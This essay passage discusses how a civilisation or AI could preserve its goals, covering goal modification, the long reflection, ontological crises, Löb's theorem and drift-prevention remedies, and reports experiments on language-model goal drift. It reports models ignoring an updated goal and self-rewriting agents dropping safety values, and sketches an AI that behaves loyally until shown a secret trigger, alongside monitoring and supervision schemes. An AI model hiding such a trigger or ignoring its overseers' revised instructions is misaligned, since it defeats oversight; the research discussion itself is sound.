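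In all these cases, the change helps only if other agents can detect it and rule out trickery, such as a hidden virus that would later restore the old goals. An agent with no powerful neighbours would gain little from reassuring others. Miller and colleagues therefore expect an AI far more powerful than any other agent to keep its original goals, and one that faces a few powerful rivals to modify them. Under extreme competition, they expect agents to give up nearly everything they cared about unless they can agree on a limit. By this reasoning, a singleton would have less reason to change its goals than a power with rivals, at least until it met aliens.

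### Approved changes that add up to a disaster

An agent can approve of each change to its goals at the time and still end up with goals it would never have accepted at the start. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance. To make sure they can trust each other, both change their goals to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. A more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

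Suppose that, without the alliance, the paperclip maker could have expected to make 100 paperclips. War would leave the allies with 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, while surrender would lead to no paperclips and 200 thumbtacks. The two counts average 40 for war and 100 for surrender, so the allies surrender. The paperclip maker approved of both changes to its goals, but it now hates paperclips, which were all it originally wanted.

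The agent could have prevented this by agreeing to the first change only if any later change also had to serve its original goal. It would then have chosen war, because 40 paperclips are better than none. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent might require any change to serve every set of goals it has had. But an agent that wanted to be trusted could not leave itself an easy way to change its goals back.

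A civilisation in which each generation approves only the next small revision runs the same risk. To preserve its founders' goals, it would also have to ask whether the founders would have approved of each revision.

### Reasons to fix a society's goals

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that something would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he cares about other people, fairness and the law. His subject is power-seeking, but the distinction applies to goal preservation too. People could accept that fixing their society's goals would be the surest way to achieve them, and still refuse to fix them because they cared about their descendants' freedom.

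A society also has no single set of present goals for judging its options. Its members may want to fix some goals because they fear what their successors would do. A country that has just ended slavery, for example, might want to ensure that it never returns. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson suspects that many people want to limit competition between values because they believe they already know which values are best and fear that those values would lose.

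Others may want to make a compromise permanent. Two religious communities might agree to tolerate each other but worry that whichever grows faster will later break the agreement. As in Alice's case, a change of goals could solve the problem. If both communities came to value toleration for its own sake and could show that they had, each would have less to fear from the other's growth.

Some dangers are also a reason to make lasting rules. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has a 1% chance of destroying civilisation in each century. Civilisation then has about a 37% chance of surviving for 10,000 years. A ban that cut the risk to 0.1% a century would raise that chance to 90%, but if a later generation repealed the ban after 1,000 years, the chance would be only 40%. People might therefore want to prevent future voters from repealing such a ban. A society can permanently forbid a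 weapon while leaving its other goals open to change.

### Reasons to leave goals open

The main reason not to fix goals is that the present ones may be wrong. People who owned slaves often thought their values were sound, and people today may be making mistakes that their descendants will find just as shocking. A civilisation that fixed its goals now would lose the chance to discover those mistakes.

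Waiting has risks of its own, because someone with worse goals might seize power in the meantime. As an invented example, suppose the best goals would produce a future worth 100 and any others a future worth 20. A society is 60% confident in its present goals, so fixing them now is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68.

If the society reflects first, it has a 90% chance of finding the best goals, so reflection is worth 92 if nothing goes wrong, compared with 68 for fixing its goals now. If a seizure of power would make the future worth nothing, reflection is the better choice as long as the chance of a seizure is below 1 − 68 ÷ 92, or about 26%. But a society that was 95% confident in its goals would value fixing them at 96, and would see no reason to wait even if waiting were safe. The people most eager to fix goals may therefore be the most confident, whether or not their confidence is justified.

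A civilisation might also choose not to fix its goals out of respect for later generations. Parents influence what their children value, but most would not make it impossible for them ever to disagree. People who could design their descendants' minds might reply that those descendants would be glad to have the values they were given. Their gladness would be weak support for those values, since the designers could have made them equally glad to have almost any others.

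Disagreement could also keep goals open. Suppose a society has three groups of equal size. Each would most like to fix its own goals, would next prefer to leave everything open, and would least like to fix another group's goals. Any proposal to fix one group's goals then loses by two to one. But a group with enough power could ignore the vote, and two groups might agree on a compromise that they both prefer to leaving goals open.

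### The long reflection

MacAskill proposes that humanity make as much moral progress as possible before it fixes any goals. In *What We Owe the Future* he describes an ideal he calls the long reflection, a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and can debate what a good life and a flourishing society would be. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as locking in values or settling other star systems.

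In the passages that Hanson quotes, MacAskill favours keeping options open in the meantime. He wants to prevent smaller lock-ins, encourage political experiments and protect the kinds of free speech that help better ideas spread. He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. He does not want growth to determine which values prevail, because a society with more children or faster growth isn't necessarily morally better.

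He recognises that people in such a period would have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, and calls this the "lock-in paradox". He expects that without any permanent rules, cultural evolution would favour ideologies whose followers build the strongest armies and suppress their rivals.

Hanson has two main objections. He doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far, so he doubts that it will in future. He also thinks that any central power strong enough to protect a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, might fix everyone's values itself. He accepts that competition could eventually make values converge, but guesses that a central power regulating competition would make them converge much faster.

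The second objection seems more serious. Deliberation may have had little influence in the past because rulers had no reason to wait for its results, and a long reflection would be an attempt to change that. But the institution that made everyone wait would need to be powerful and to stay trustworthy throughout. If it had a 0.1% chance each year of seizing control for its own ends, the chance of it never doing so would be 90% over 100 years, 61% over 500 and 37% over 1,000. A society that could accept at most a 26% risk, as in the example above, would have to finish reflecting within about 300 years.

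Several institutions that could block one another might be safer than a single one, but they would find it harder to stop a country from racing ahead. A society would therefore have to weigh the dangers of institutions that are too strong against those of institutions that are too weak. Hanson thinks MacAskill overlooks the dangers of too much strength. Hanson accepts that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt, and his objection is much weaker against debate that needs no central power to protect it.

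### Whether reflection would lead to agreement

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that reflection might lead people with very different values to similar conclusions. If it did, disagreement over which goals to fix would be much less of an obstacle, and a civilisation's final goals would depend less on who held power when it began to reflect.

People who changed their minds in this way did not necessarily undergo goal drift. Someone who opposes cruelty because she wants to do what is right may later learn that fish can suffer, and start to object to the way people kill them. She has kept her goal of doing what is right, and that goal led her to revise her list of moral concerns.

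Reflection would not have this authority for everyone. An egoist who wants only his own pleasure may have no interest in learning what is right, and Southan agrees that such a person might want to remain an egoist even if there are objective moral truths. If a government made him reflect and he became an altruist, this would be drift by the standard of his earlier goals. Reflection might also lead people to agree about what is right without making them want to do it, in which case their goals would still differ.

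Even someone who welcomes reflection may struggle to say in advance which changes to her values she would approve of. She might trust the method but be appalled by the result, as the paperclip maker would have been. If she required every conclusion to satisfy her original values, she could never discover that those values were mistaken, but without any requirements she could not tell an improvement from clever manipulation. She might instead set conditions for the process, such as that nobody lied to her and that she heard the best arguments on each side.

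Agreement among people who talk to one another is poor evidence that reflection leads people to the same values, because they may be imitating each other or trying to get along. Suppose two societies start 100 points apart on some moral scale, and in each generation both move a quarter of the way towards the other's position. The gap halves each generation and falls below one point after seven, even if neither society has heard a good argument.

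A better test would give the same facts and arguments to many separate groups with different starting values and check whether their differences kept shrinking. If a gap of 100 points fell to 20 and stayed there, reflection would have removed much of the disagreement but not all of it. Researchers could also vary the order of the arguments. If the order had a lasting effect, the groups' conclusions would depend on chance as well as on the quality of the reasoning.

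With digital minds, researchers could have many exact copies of one person reflect separately on their values. If the copies reached very different conclusions, there would be little reason to expect people with different values to agree. If each person's copies agreed with one another but not with the copies of other people, reflection would produce consistent results for each person, but those results would still depend on the person's starting point.

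Experiments on humans alone would leave a further doubt, because humans have similar brains and needs. Separate groups might agree that pain is bad because they all feel it, rather than because any mind that reflected would reach that view. The most informative experiments would include minds with quite different basic motives, and would have to check whether those minds acted on their conclusions.

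## Whether goals can survive learning and self-improvement

A civilisation that decides to keep its goals and stores them without error could still lose them through learning. Whoever applies the goals will face situations that the civilisation's founders never saw, and must keep learning to handle them well. That learning can change what they want or how they interpret the goals.

### Interpreting a stored goal

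Suppose the founders of a town leave the instruction "keep the river clean". A thousand years later the wording is unchanged, but engineers can now release harmless bacteria that eat pollution and turn the water green. The town's officials have to decide whether green water is clean. If they decide it is, and their successors make a few more such decisions, the town may end up with a river the founders would have called filthy.

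Error correction cannot prevent this, because a learning program that runs without any fault can still change a mind in ways nobody predicted.

How much learning can change a goal depends partly on whether a mind stores the goal separately from what it learns. A chess program can store the rule that checkmate wins separately from its knowledge of good positions, so learning more about positions doesn't change its goal. A nurse's kindness consists largely of habits, such as noticing when a patient is frightened. After ten years on an overcrowded ward, she may have learned not to notice, although she would still say that she cares about her patients.

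Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it may be possible to build AGI like the chess program, but humans, the only known general intelligence, seem more like the nurse. Developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals might be able to leave out some causes of goal drift in humans, such as ageing and social pressure, but the AI would still need to take in new information to act competently in a changing world.

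Keeping a goal in a separate place does not fully protect it either. An AI with the goal of keeping patients healthy relies on its own idea of health, and if that idea changes, the AI will pursue something different even though the stored goal is the same. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) draws a similar distinction for agents based on language models. In "commitment drift", the goal is missing from the information the agent is working with. In "binding drift", the goal and the things it concerns are both present, but the agent loses the connection between them. For example, an assistant asked to cancel a customer's older order might forget the request (commitment drift), or remember it but cancel the newer order (binding drift).

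### When science discards the terms of a goal

A goal is most at risk of losing its meaning when a mind replaces its whole model of the world. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, an "ontology" being an agent's model of its environment. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic or even clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. It still remembers its goal perfectly, but it can no longer work out which states of the world satisfy that goal.

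The agent needs a way to translate the goal into its new model. De Blanc tests one method on a simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost square. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

His method looks for a translation between the two models that makes their predictions about the results of moving, and about what the agent will see, match as closely as possible. The agent then scores each new square by the old square or squares it corresponds to. In the best of ten attempts, the ends of the new corridor corresponded to the ends of the old one, and the squares next to the new ends corresponded to the squares next to the old ends. The middle square had no single counterpart, so the method divided it about equally between the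 two old middle squares. The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

Other goals would translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give that square a score of 1 and the new middle square a score of about 0.5. The agent would then partly want to stand on a square that did not exist in its old model.

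De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and is impractical to calculate for large ones. It also relies on the old and new models making similar predictions, which may not help with the goals that people care about most. Suppose a religious civilisation sets out to save souls and later adopts a science that doesn't include them. It might decide that "souls" had meant persons, or minds, or anything that can suffer. Its treatment of animals and digital minds would depend heavily on which translation it chose, and no experiment could show which one the founders would have chosen.

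A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its sensors can stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a sensor reading is only a proxy for what the designer wants. An agent whose goal is to make a thermometer read 20 degrees could warm the thermometer and leave the room cold.

Many changes in scientific theory don't disrupt people's goals in practice. People kept heating their houses after physicists changed their theory of heat, because they wanted to be comfortable and their idea of comfort didn't depend on what heat was. A goal tied to familiar experience may survive a scientific revolution better than one stated in the technical terms of its time. But a civilisation that redesigned its own minds might change its experiences as well as its theories.

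### A billion changes

A civilisation that keeps improving its AI will run risks like these repeatedly. Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI that modifies itself a billion times in succession is effectively guaranteed to go wrong if it does not prove that each change is correct, because every change then brings a separate chance of failure.

The formula for a goal's survival over time also applies here, with the number of changes in place of the number of years. If each change has the same independent chance p of corrupting the goal, the probability that the goal survives n changes is very nearly e^(−pn). The chances of corruption in the table are invented.

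| Chance of corruption at each change | Goal intact after 1,000 changes | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically nil | practically nil |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | practically nil |
| 1 in 1 billion | over 99.999% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | over 99.999% | 99.999% | 99% |

If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of altering a civilisation's goals, the probability that the goals survive a billion changes is about e^(−1,000), a decimal with more than 400 zeros before the first non-zero digit. A civilisation that made 1,000 changes a year would reach a billion in a million years.

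Yudkowsky does not claim that proofs would remove all risk. The AI might prove a statement that describes the wrong goal, for instance, or rely on false assumptions about its own hardware. But such a mistake would affect every change in the same way, so the risk would not grow with the number of changes. If there were a 10% chance that the proofs rested on such a mistake, and they were otherwise reliable, the goal would have a 90% chance of surviving any number of changes.

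The argument depends on the failures being independent and permanent. If a review after each change caught and reversed 999 of every 1,000 corruptions, a one-in-a-million risk of corruption per change would become one in a billion, and the chance of the goal surviving a billion changes would rise from almost zero to 37%. The AI could also change itself less often. Even with a one-in-a-million risk per change, it could make 10,000 changes and still have a 99% chance of keeping its goal. Competitors who improved faster might then overtake it, so this option suits a civilisation without rivals.

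### Trusting a more intelligent successor

To prove or even check that a change is safe, an AI has to judge a future version of itself that may be more intelligent than it is now. Tomasik mentions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, calls this problem Vingean reflection. The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

An AI would need to be confident that its successor will bring about a good result without knowing how. A chess beginner can be confident in this way that a grandmaster will beat her, even though she can't predict all of the grandmaster's moves. If she could, she would be able to play as well as the grandmaster. But it is much harder to tell whether a successor has done what a civilisation's founders would have wanted than to tell who has won a game of chess.

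A proof might give an AI this confidence, but a theorem in logic stands in the way. Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot foresee what the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both reason from the same axioms, the AI has to prove that those axioms never lead to a false conclusion.

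Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that a given statement is true if it is provable, then it can prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could prove every statement, including false ones, and would be inconsistent. So an AI with consistent axioms cannot prove in general that whatever a successor with the same axioms proves is true.

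It could give the guarantee to a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could approve only one whose axioms were weaker still. An AI that started with 1,000 layers of axioms and lost one at each replacement would have none left after 1,000 replacements. Researchers have looked for "tiling" agents, which could keep approving successors like themselves without this loss.

According to the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), formal models have shown that self-modifying agents can keep their goals, but only if the agents are idealised and certain conditions hold. It is still unclear how these results apply to AI systems that revise themselves over long periods. The survey adds that an AI may revise the process it uses to improve itself, including that process's safeguards. A successor might accept changes that its predecessor would have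 rejected, so any guarantee has to be checked again whenever that process changes.

Löb's theorem limits only what an AI can prove. People trust calculators and doctors without proof, and an AI could likewise accept strong evidence that its successor was safe. But it would risk being wrong each time, and even a tiny risk would add up over a billion changes.

Proof may also be impractical for the kinds of AI that people are likely to build. Tomasik thinks AGI will most plausibly come from learning systems that nobody fully understands. Like the AI researcher Mark Waser in 2014, he suspects that the easier a system is to prove things about, the less capable it is of "unbounded learning". An engineer can prove that a set of traffic lights will never show green in both directions because she can list the lights' few possible states, but she couldn't make such a list for a mind that keeps forming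 new concepts. Even if a small part of the mind held its goal and provably never changed, that part would have to refer to concepts in the part that learns, and those could change. Neither Tomasik nor Waser has shown that the trade-off is unavoidable, but if it is, a civilisation would have to give up either some of its progress or its best protection against drift.

Without proofs, a civilisation would have to rely on testing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that someone with unlimited digital copies of a person should be able to gain an excellent understanding of what he wanted. She could hold thousands of conversations with the copies, put some under stress, give others drugs, and let some spend years in different surroundings, while other programs watched their simulated brains for signs of lying.

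Even tests like these could miss an AI that behaves badly only in a situation the testers can't create. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be practically impossible, but anyone who sees the factors can check them by multiplying. An AI could be loyal until somebody showed it the factors of a particular number, and testers who couldn't find those factors would never see it misbehave. To guard against this, a supervisor could take over whenever the AI met an unprecedented situation, or the testers could read the AI's intentions directly from its internal workings.

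After a great deal of work, researchers at OpenAI understood a small part of one neural network in detail. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that AGI could do this work on a much larger scale. They think it more likely than not that an institution could make its AI highly transparent if it was willing to devote a lot of resources to doing so. They also suggest making each new system only slightly more capable than the last, so that several older systems, with more combined computing power than the new one, could check its decisions. An institution could also avoid the difficulty by never improving its AI.

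### Remedies and their costs

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. Their remedies do not depend on any single AI keeping its goals forever, but each has a drawback.

An institution can stop drift that builds up through experience by restarting a stored copy of an original mind to judge each important or unfamiliar decision. Its other AI systems would only have to follow the judge. Supervisors could check whether a system predicted the judge's answers accurately and aimed to act on them, which may be easier than checking whether it shared a complicated set of values.

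The judge would still have to learn about the present, and whoever chose what to tell it could influence its answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest restarting many copies of the judge, giving each the evidence in a different order, and letting some of them advise on how to inform the others. If the copies' answers depended on the order, the institution would have reason to suspect drift.

This would take time and computing power, and colonies thousands of light-years away could not wait for a ruling. Resetting minds in this way might also be cruel. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that doing it to human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might deserve moral consideration too.

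Majority decisions would protect against random drift, in which a few copies go wrong while the rest do not, but they can make systematic drift worse. Suppose 101 copies independently consider an argument for abandoning the original goal. If each has a 40% chance of accepting it, the chance that a majority will accept it is only about 2%. If each has a 60% chance, that figure rises to about 98%. Voting therefore turns a moderate tendency in either direction into near-certainty. The institution also has to run 101 minds to do the work of one.

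Supervision by less exposed copies of an AI deals with some of this systematic drift. For example, an AI might spend years on a new theory but need approval for each conclusion from copies of itself that had spent much less time on it. If a long chain of reasoning had gradually changed the AI's values, a copy that read a short, accurate summary of its conclusions might be appalled.

But a supervisor that knows less will sometimes reject good ideas because it does not understand them. A medieval doctor who had to approve the work of a modern hospital would block many useful treatments. If the supervisor studied the whole argument to judge it fairly, the argument might change the supervisor's values too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that tools for reading an AI's internal workings could let the supervisor detect a change in the AI's goals without being exposed to the reasons for it.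 Even if only a few supervisors remained unaffected, they could raise the alarm and have the others reset.

The most drastic remedy is to stop asking dangerous questions. If some argument regularly led AI systems to disagree or to doubt their founders' principles, an institution could train simple programs to recognise the argument and keep it away from everyone else. It could settle the dilemmas the argument raised by choosing a safe but not ideal option. It could give up philosophy altogether and, in the extreme case, all technological and social change. Even incoherent values could then last, because nobody would ever discover that they were incoherent.

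This would stop drift caused by new ideas, but it would bring the usual stagnation, leaving the civilisation unable to correct its values or prepare for new dangers. People who valued knowledge or freedom of thought would also have to give up part of what they wanted to preserve.

All these remedies can also prevent changes that the founders would have welcomed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hope that many institutions would want reflection and learning to influence their values. Such an institution could not reject every conclusion that surprised the original minds.

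### A flaw the founders share

A mistake in the founders' own reasoning could pass nearly all these checks. Suppose the founders want to protect every creature that can feel pain, but unthinkingly assume that any creature in pain makes some sound. Long after their deaths, their civilisation creates digital minds that suffer without making a sound, and an AI recommends using them as cheap labour. The restored founders, the majority of copies and the less exposed supervisors all approve because they share the assumption, just as every AI in the civilisation devoted to happiness accepted the same flawed argument.

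The institution still has the founders' goal of protecting creatures that can feel pain, and it applies that goal exactly as they would have. But it causes the suffering they wanted to prevent. It has kept their goal if that requires only that they would approve of what happens, but not if it requires achieving what they cared about.

Halting inquiry would help only if it happened to stop the civilisation before it created these minds. Judges with different backgrounds and ways of reasoning might be a better safeguard, because one of them might ask whether silent creatures suffer. But people who reason differently often want different things too. The institution would then have to decide whether a judge who disagreed had found a mistake or had a different goal, and the stored minds could not settle this if they shared the mistake.

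Goals could last even if the objection is right. An institution could follow its founders' flawed judgement for a billion years, and its behaviour might look perfectly stable from the outside. But that stability would be poor evidence that the founders would be satisfied if they understood the results.

### Goal drift in present AI systems

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems keep to a goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models each manage a simulated investment fund. Each model's standing instructions gave it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No investment could serve both goals. News stories and emails from colleagues and clients then pushed the model towards the other goal without directly telling it to switch.

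A drift score measured how much this pressure changed the model's investments. For example, if the model put 80% of its money into suitable companies without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, models told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the models that the stated goal was their only goal nearly eliminated the drift.

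In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions later, and then go back to reducing emissions. One of the weaker models, GPT-4o mini, drifted substantially after pursuing profit for 16 simulated quarters. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pursued profit for up to 64 quarters, and in 240 runs its drift score for new investments never rose above zero. The models were generally worse at selling the unsuitable shares they already owned than at avoiding new ones.

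Arike and colleagues also tested possible causes of the drift. When they replaced the record of the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, nearly all the drift scores fell substantially, so distance from the original instruction probably doesn't fully explain the drift. When they kept the structure of the record but replaced the model's own replies with random text, drift increased as the record got longer. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as the nurse keeps acting from habit. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. In coding agents, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) identifies accumulated context as one likely cause of drift, along with outside pressure and how well the assigned goal fits the model's own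 values.

Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of it with seven newer models or variants and found practically no drift over 30 steps. They then had these models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted from its goal. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In the hardest version, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited.

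Another test by Menon and colleagues shows why persistence alone is not enough. They changed the goal in a model's standing instructions after 15 steps. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model Qwen3 consistently went on pursuing the old goal. They were ignoring their new goal, though someone who looked only at their investments might have called them steadfast.

Inherited drift could also weaken the remedy of restarting an original mind as a judge. That mind would have to learn about the present from records made by a civilisation that might already have drifted. If it tended to continue the patterns in those records, it would offer much less protection than one would expect from its unchanged values. Current language models may have this weakness for reasons that do not apply to future minds, but the experiment gives designers something specific to test.

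Two further experiments let AI systems rewrite some of their own instructions. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short statements of values, such as a preference for bold changes or for caution. In the main experiments, the software restored the original statement before each of 15 working sessions, and agents with different values wrote noticeably different programs. When the researchers also let the agents revise their statements on one task, the differences in performance between the groups shrank about threefold. A preliminary analysis found that most of the revised statements had become specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

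This resembles a small trial of restoring an original goal, and it suggests that working on a task can gradually weaken an agent's values if nobody restores them. But the threefold figure measures the programs' performance, which is only indirect evidence of the agents' values. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) proposes a related explanation for why agents that learn from their own experience may become less safe: their safety training may be shallow, and repeated success at tasks may teach them to neglect it.

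In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six language models repeatedly rewrite their own standing instructions in 54 runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity were among the stated values in most of each model's runs, and they were still there after 100 revisions in the longest run. In 22 runs, however, the model dropped vocabulary it had used earlier for at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty).

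These results concern what the models wrote about themselves, and Stroganov did not test whether they behaved accordingly. He did test whether they could judge their own revisions, by having a model compare answers produced under the old and new instructions without knowing which was which. He did this for a sample of revisions. GPT-4o had no reliable preference in any of 20 comparisons, although it had adopted all of those revisions as improvements. GPT-5.1 preferred the old version in 8 of 18 comparisons and the new one in 3. In 631 notes explaining their decisions, none of the models considered that a difference between two versions might be due to chance. They were judging successors no more intelligent than themselves, which should be easier than judging more intelligent ones.

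Present AI systems therefore do not keep their goals automatically, even over a few dozen steps. But nobody designed them to keep their goals for long, and most of these experiments used none of the remedies available to a determined institution. Arike's team also studied only goals given in written instructions, which may be less stable than goals built into a model by training. They advised against using their test to compare future models, and within a year newer models could largely pass its basic version.

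We can infer just as little about very long periods from success on such tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong investment in 240 runs, but a model with a true failure rate of 1.2% per run would do as well about one time in twenty. By the same standard, showing that the rate was below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

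## What biological evolution shows about stability and change

Living things have copied information for roughly four billion years, so their history is the longest record we have of what persists and what changes through repeated copying. To learn about goals from it, we first have to decide what in biology corresponds to a goal.

### Genes, traits and drives

Evolution has no original goal from which life could drift. Natural selection is only the process by which variants that leave more descendants become more common, though people sometimes describe it as evolution "wanting" organisms to spread their genes. People who use contraception satisfy a desire that became common because it led to children, while avoiding having children. This does not mean they have failed at a purpose that evolution gave them.

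A gene is biology's closest equivalent to a written goal, such as the text of a constitution. A trait such as body size is more like the text's effects. A drive, such as hunger or the urge to care for young, best fits the meaning of "goal" used so far, because an animal pursues the object of a drive for its own sake, as when a hungry fox looks for food without thinking about descendants.

A gene can stay almost the same while its effects change. Mice and flies share a gene, called Pax6 in mice, that starts the growth of eyes. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel switched on the mouse version in other parts of developing flies, which then grew extra eyes on their legs and wings. Although the gene came from a mouse, these were fly eyes. The gene had survived for more than 500 million years, but its effect depended on the animal it was in, much as the effect of the instruction "keep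 the river clean" depends on the officials who interpret it.

Whether a drive looks stable also depends on how broadly we describe it. Hunger is ancient, but the giant panda, a member of the bear family, acquired its appetite for bamboo fairly recently. A claim that life has preserved its "goals" could therefore be true of genes or hunger but false of what the genes do or of a particular diet.

### What has lasted

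Cells wind their DNA around proteins such as histone H4, a chain of 102 amino acids. The versions in peas and cattle differ at only two of these amino acids, although plants and animals last shared an ancestor perhaps 1.5 billion years ago. Almost any change to the protein harms the cell, so selection has removed nearly every variant.

Vertebrates also share much of the brain chemistry behind their drives. Fish, lizards, birds and mammals all use dopamine when they learn which actions bring rewards, and release cortisol or a closely related hormone under stress. These systems have lasted for more than 400 million years, but they are closer to a means of forming and pursuing goals than to particular goals. Dopamine helps a finch learn where to find seeds and a cat learn how to hunt. A civilisation could likewise keep its ability to form goals for that long while abandoning all its current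 ones.

Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues (2011), in *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*, combined about 8,000 measurements of body size in mammals, birds, lizards and snakes from historical studies, fossils and comparisons between species. Body size fluctuated within limits over periods of up to about a million years, but lineages diverged more and more in size over periods of 1 million to 360 million years. The best-fitting model had small fluctuations and rare, large bursts of change. Uyeda and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations reflect local changes in a species' surroundings, while the bursts reflect permanent moves to a different way of life.

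*Pulsed evolution shaped modern vertebrate body sizes* (Landis and Schraiber, 2017) found a similar pattern using models that allow long periods of little change to end in sudden jumps. *The sudden sprints of evolution*, an article for general readers in TheScienceBreaker, reports that such models explained the data best in about a third of the 66 vertebrate groups studied, and that jumps happened roughly once every 10 million years.

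If jumps came at random at that rate, a lineage would have a 90% chance of going a million years without one, but only a 0.005% chance of going 100 million years. Body size can therefore be likely to stay stable for a million years but very unlikely to stay stable for a billion.

Evolutionary stability also depends on circumstances. *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts* explains that, in models, stable periods result from selection towards a local best size, which itself keeps moving a little. For example, a mouse that is too large may not fit into its burrow, while one that is too small loses heat too quickly. Selection doesn't favour a size because the mouse's ancestors had it, so if the best size changes permanently, the selection that used to keep mice the same size will make them larger or smaller.

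Still, a trait that can change quickly may stay within narrow limits for a long time. *Fluctuating selection*, a review of how populations adapt to variable environments, reports that a model in which the best size followed a random walk did not fit one large data set, mainly because it predicted too much change over long periods. If human nature restrains values in a similar way, they may stay closer to their starting point than Hanson's random walk suggests.

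The causes of the pattern remain uncertain. According to an Oregon State University press release about the work of Uyeda and colleagues, many species changed little while the climate changed dramatically, so climate alone does not seem to drive the bursts. The biologist Jerry Coyne was not convinced by the team's explanation and wanted researchers to test traits other than body size, as he wrote in *want evolutionary change wait a million years* (2011) on his blog Why Evolution Is True. Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2022) found in *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism* that even large or abrupt changes in mammals could result from many small steps that tended to go in one direction.

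The pattern may also make life look more stable than it is. In *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts*, De Lisle, Punzalan and colleagues (2020) modelled populations whose best size could change faster than they could adapt. Such populations die out, so they leave no changed descendants for biologists to measure. Suppose that of 100 species, 50 stay the same, 10 change and 40 die out because they cannot change fast enough. The 50 that stayed the same make up 83% of the survivors, but only half of the original species. A study of long-lived institutions would have the same bias if it left out those that collapsed because they could not adapt.

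### What has changed

DNA that has little effect on survival changes steadily by chance. Suppose a population has N copies of a stretch of DNA, and each has a probability u of mutating in each generation. On average N × u new variants appear. A variant that makes no difference to survival has the same chance as any other copy of eventually replacing all the rest, which is 1/N. The number of new variants per generation that will eventually take over is therefore

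N × u × (1/N) = u,

whatever the size of the population. *Bursts of amino acid replacements in protein evolution* describes the result as a "molecular clock", in which neutral stretches of DNA change at the rate at which they mutate.

Each base (a single "letter") in human DNA that does nothing useful changes about once every two billion years. At that rate, two such sequences that separated 1.5 billion years ago would now differ at about two-thirds of their bases. Two random sequences differ at three-quarters, so hardly any trace of the original would remain. Cells copy the histone H4 gene with much the same machinery as this DNA, but H4 has lasted because cells depend on it.

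Drives can also disappear when they stop being useful. The ancestors of cats lived on meat, so the ability to taste sugar gave them little advantage. Mutations disabled a gene needed to taste it, and cats today are indifferent to sweetness. Many species of cuckoo build nests and raise their own chicks, but the common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves. Even an urge as important as parental care can disappear when a lineage evolves another way to reproduce.

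Even small genetic changes can affect what an animal seeks. Prairie voles usually form lasting pairs, while male meadow voles mostly do not. In 2004, researchers added extra copies of one receptor gene to part of the brain's reward system in male meadow voles, and the voles became much more likely to stay close to a familiar partner. Most drives probably depend on many genes, but the experiment shows that an old reward system can come to favour something new without changing much.

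### How cells preserve information

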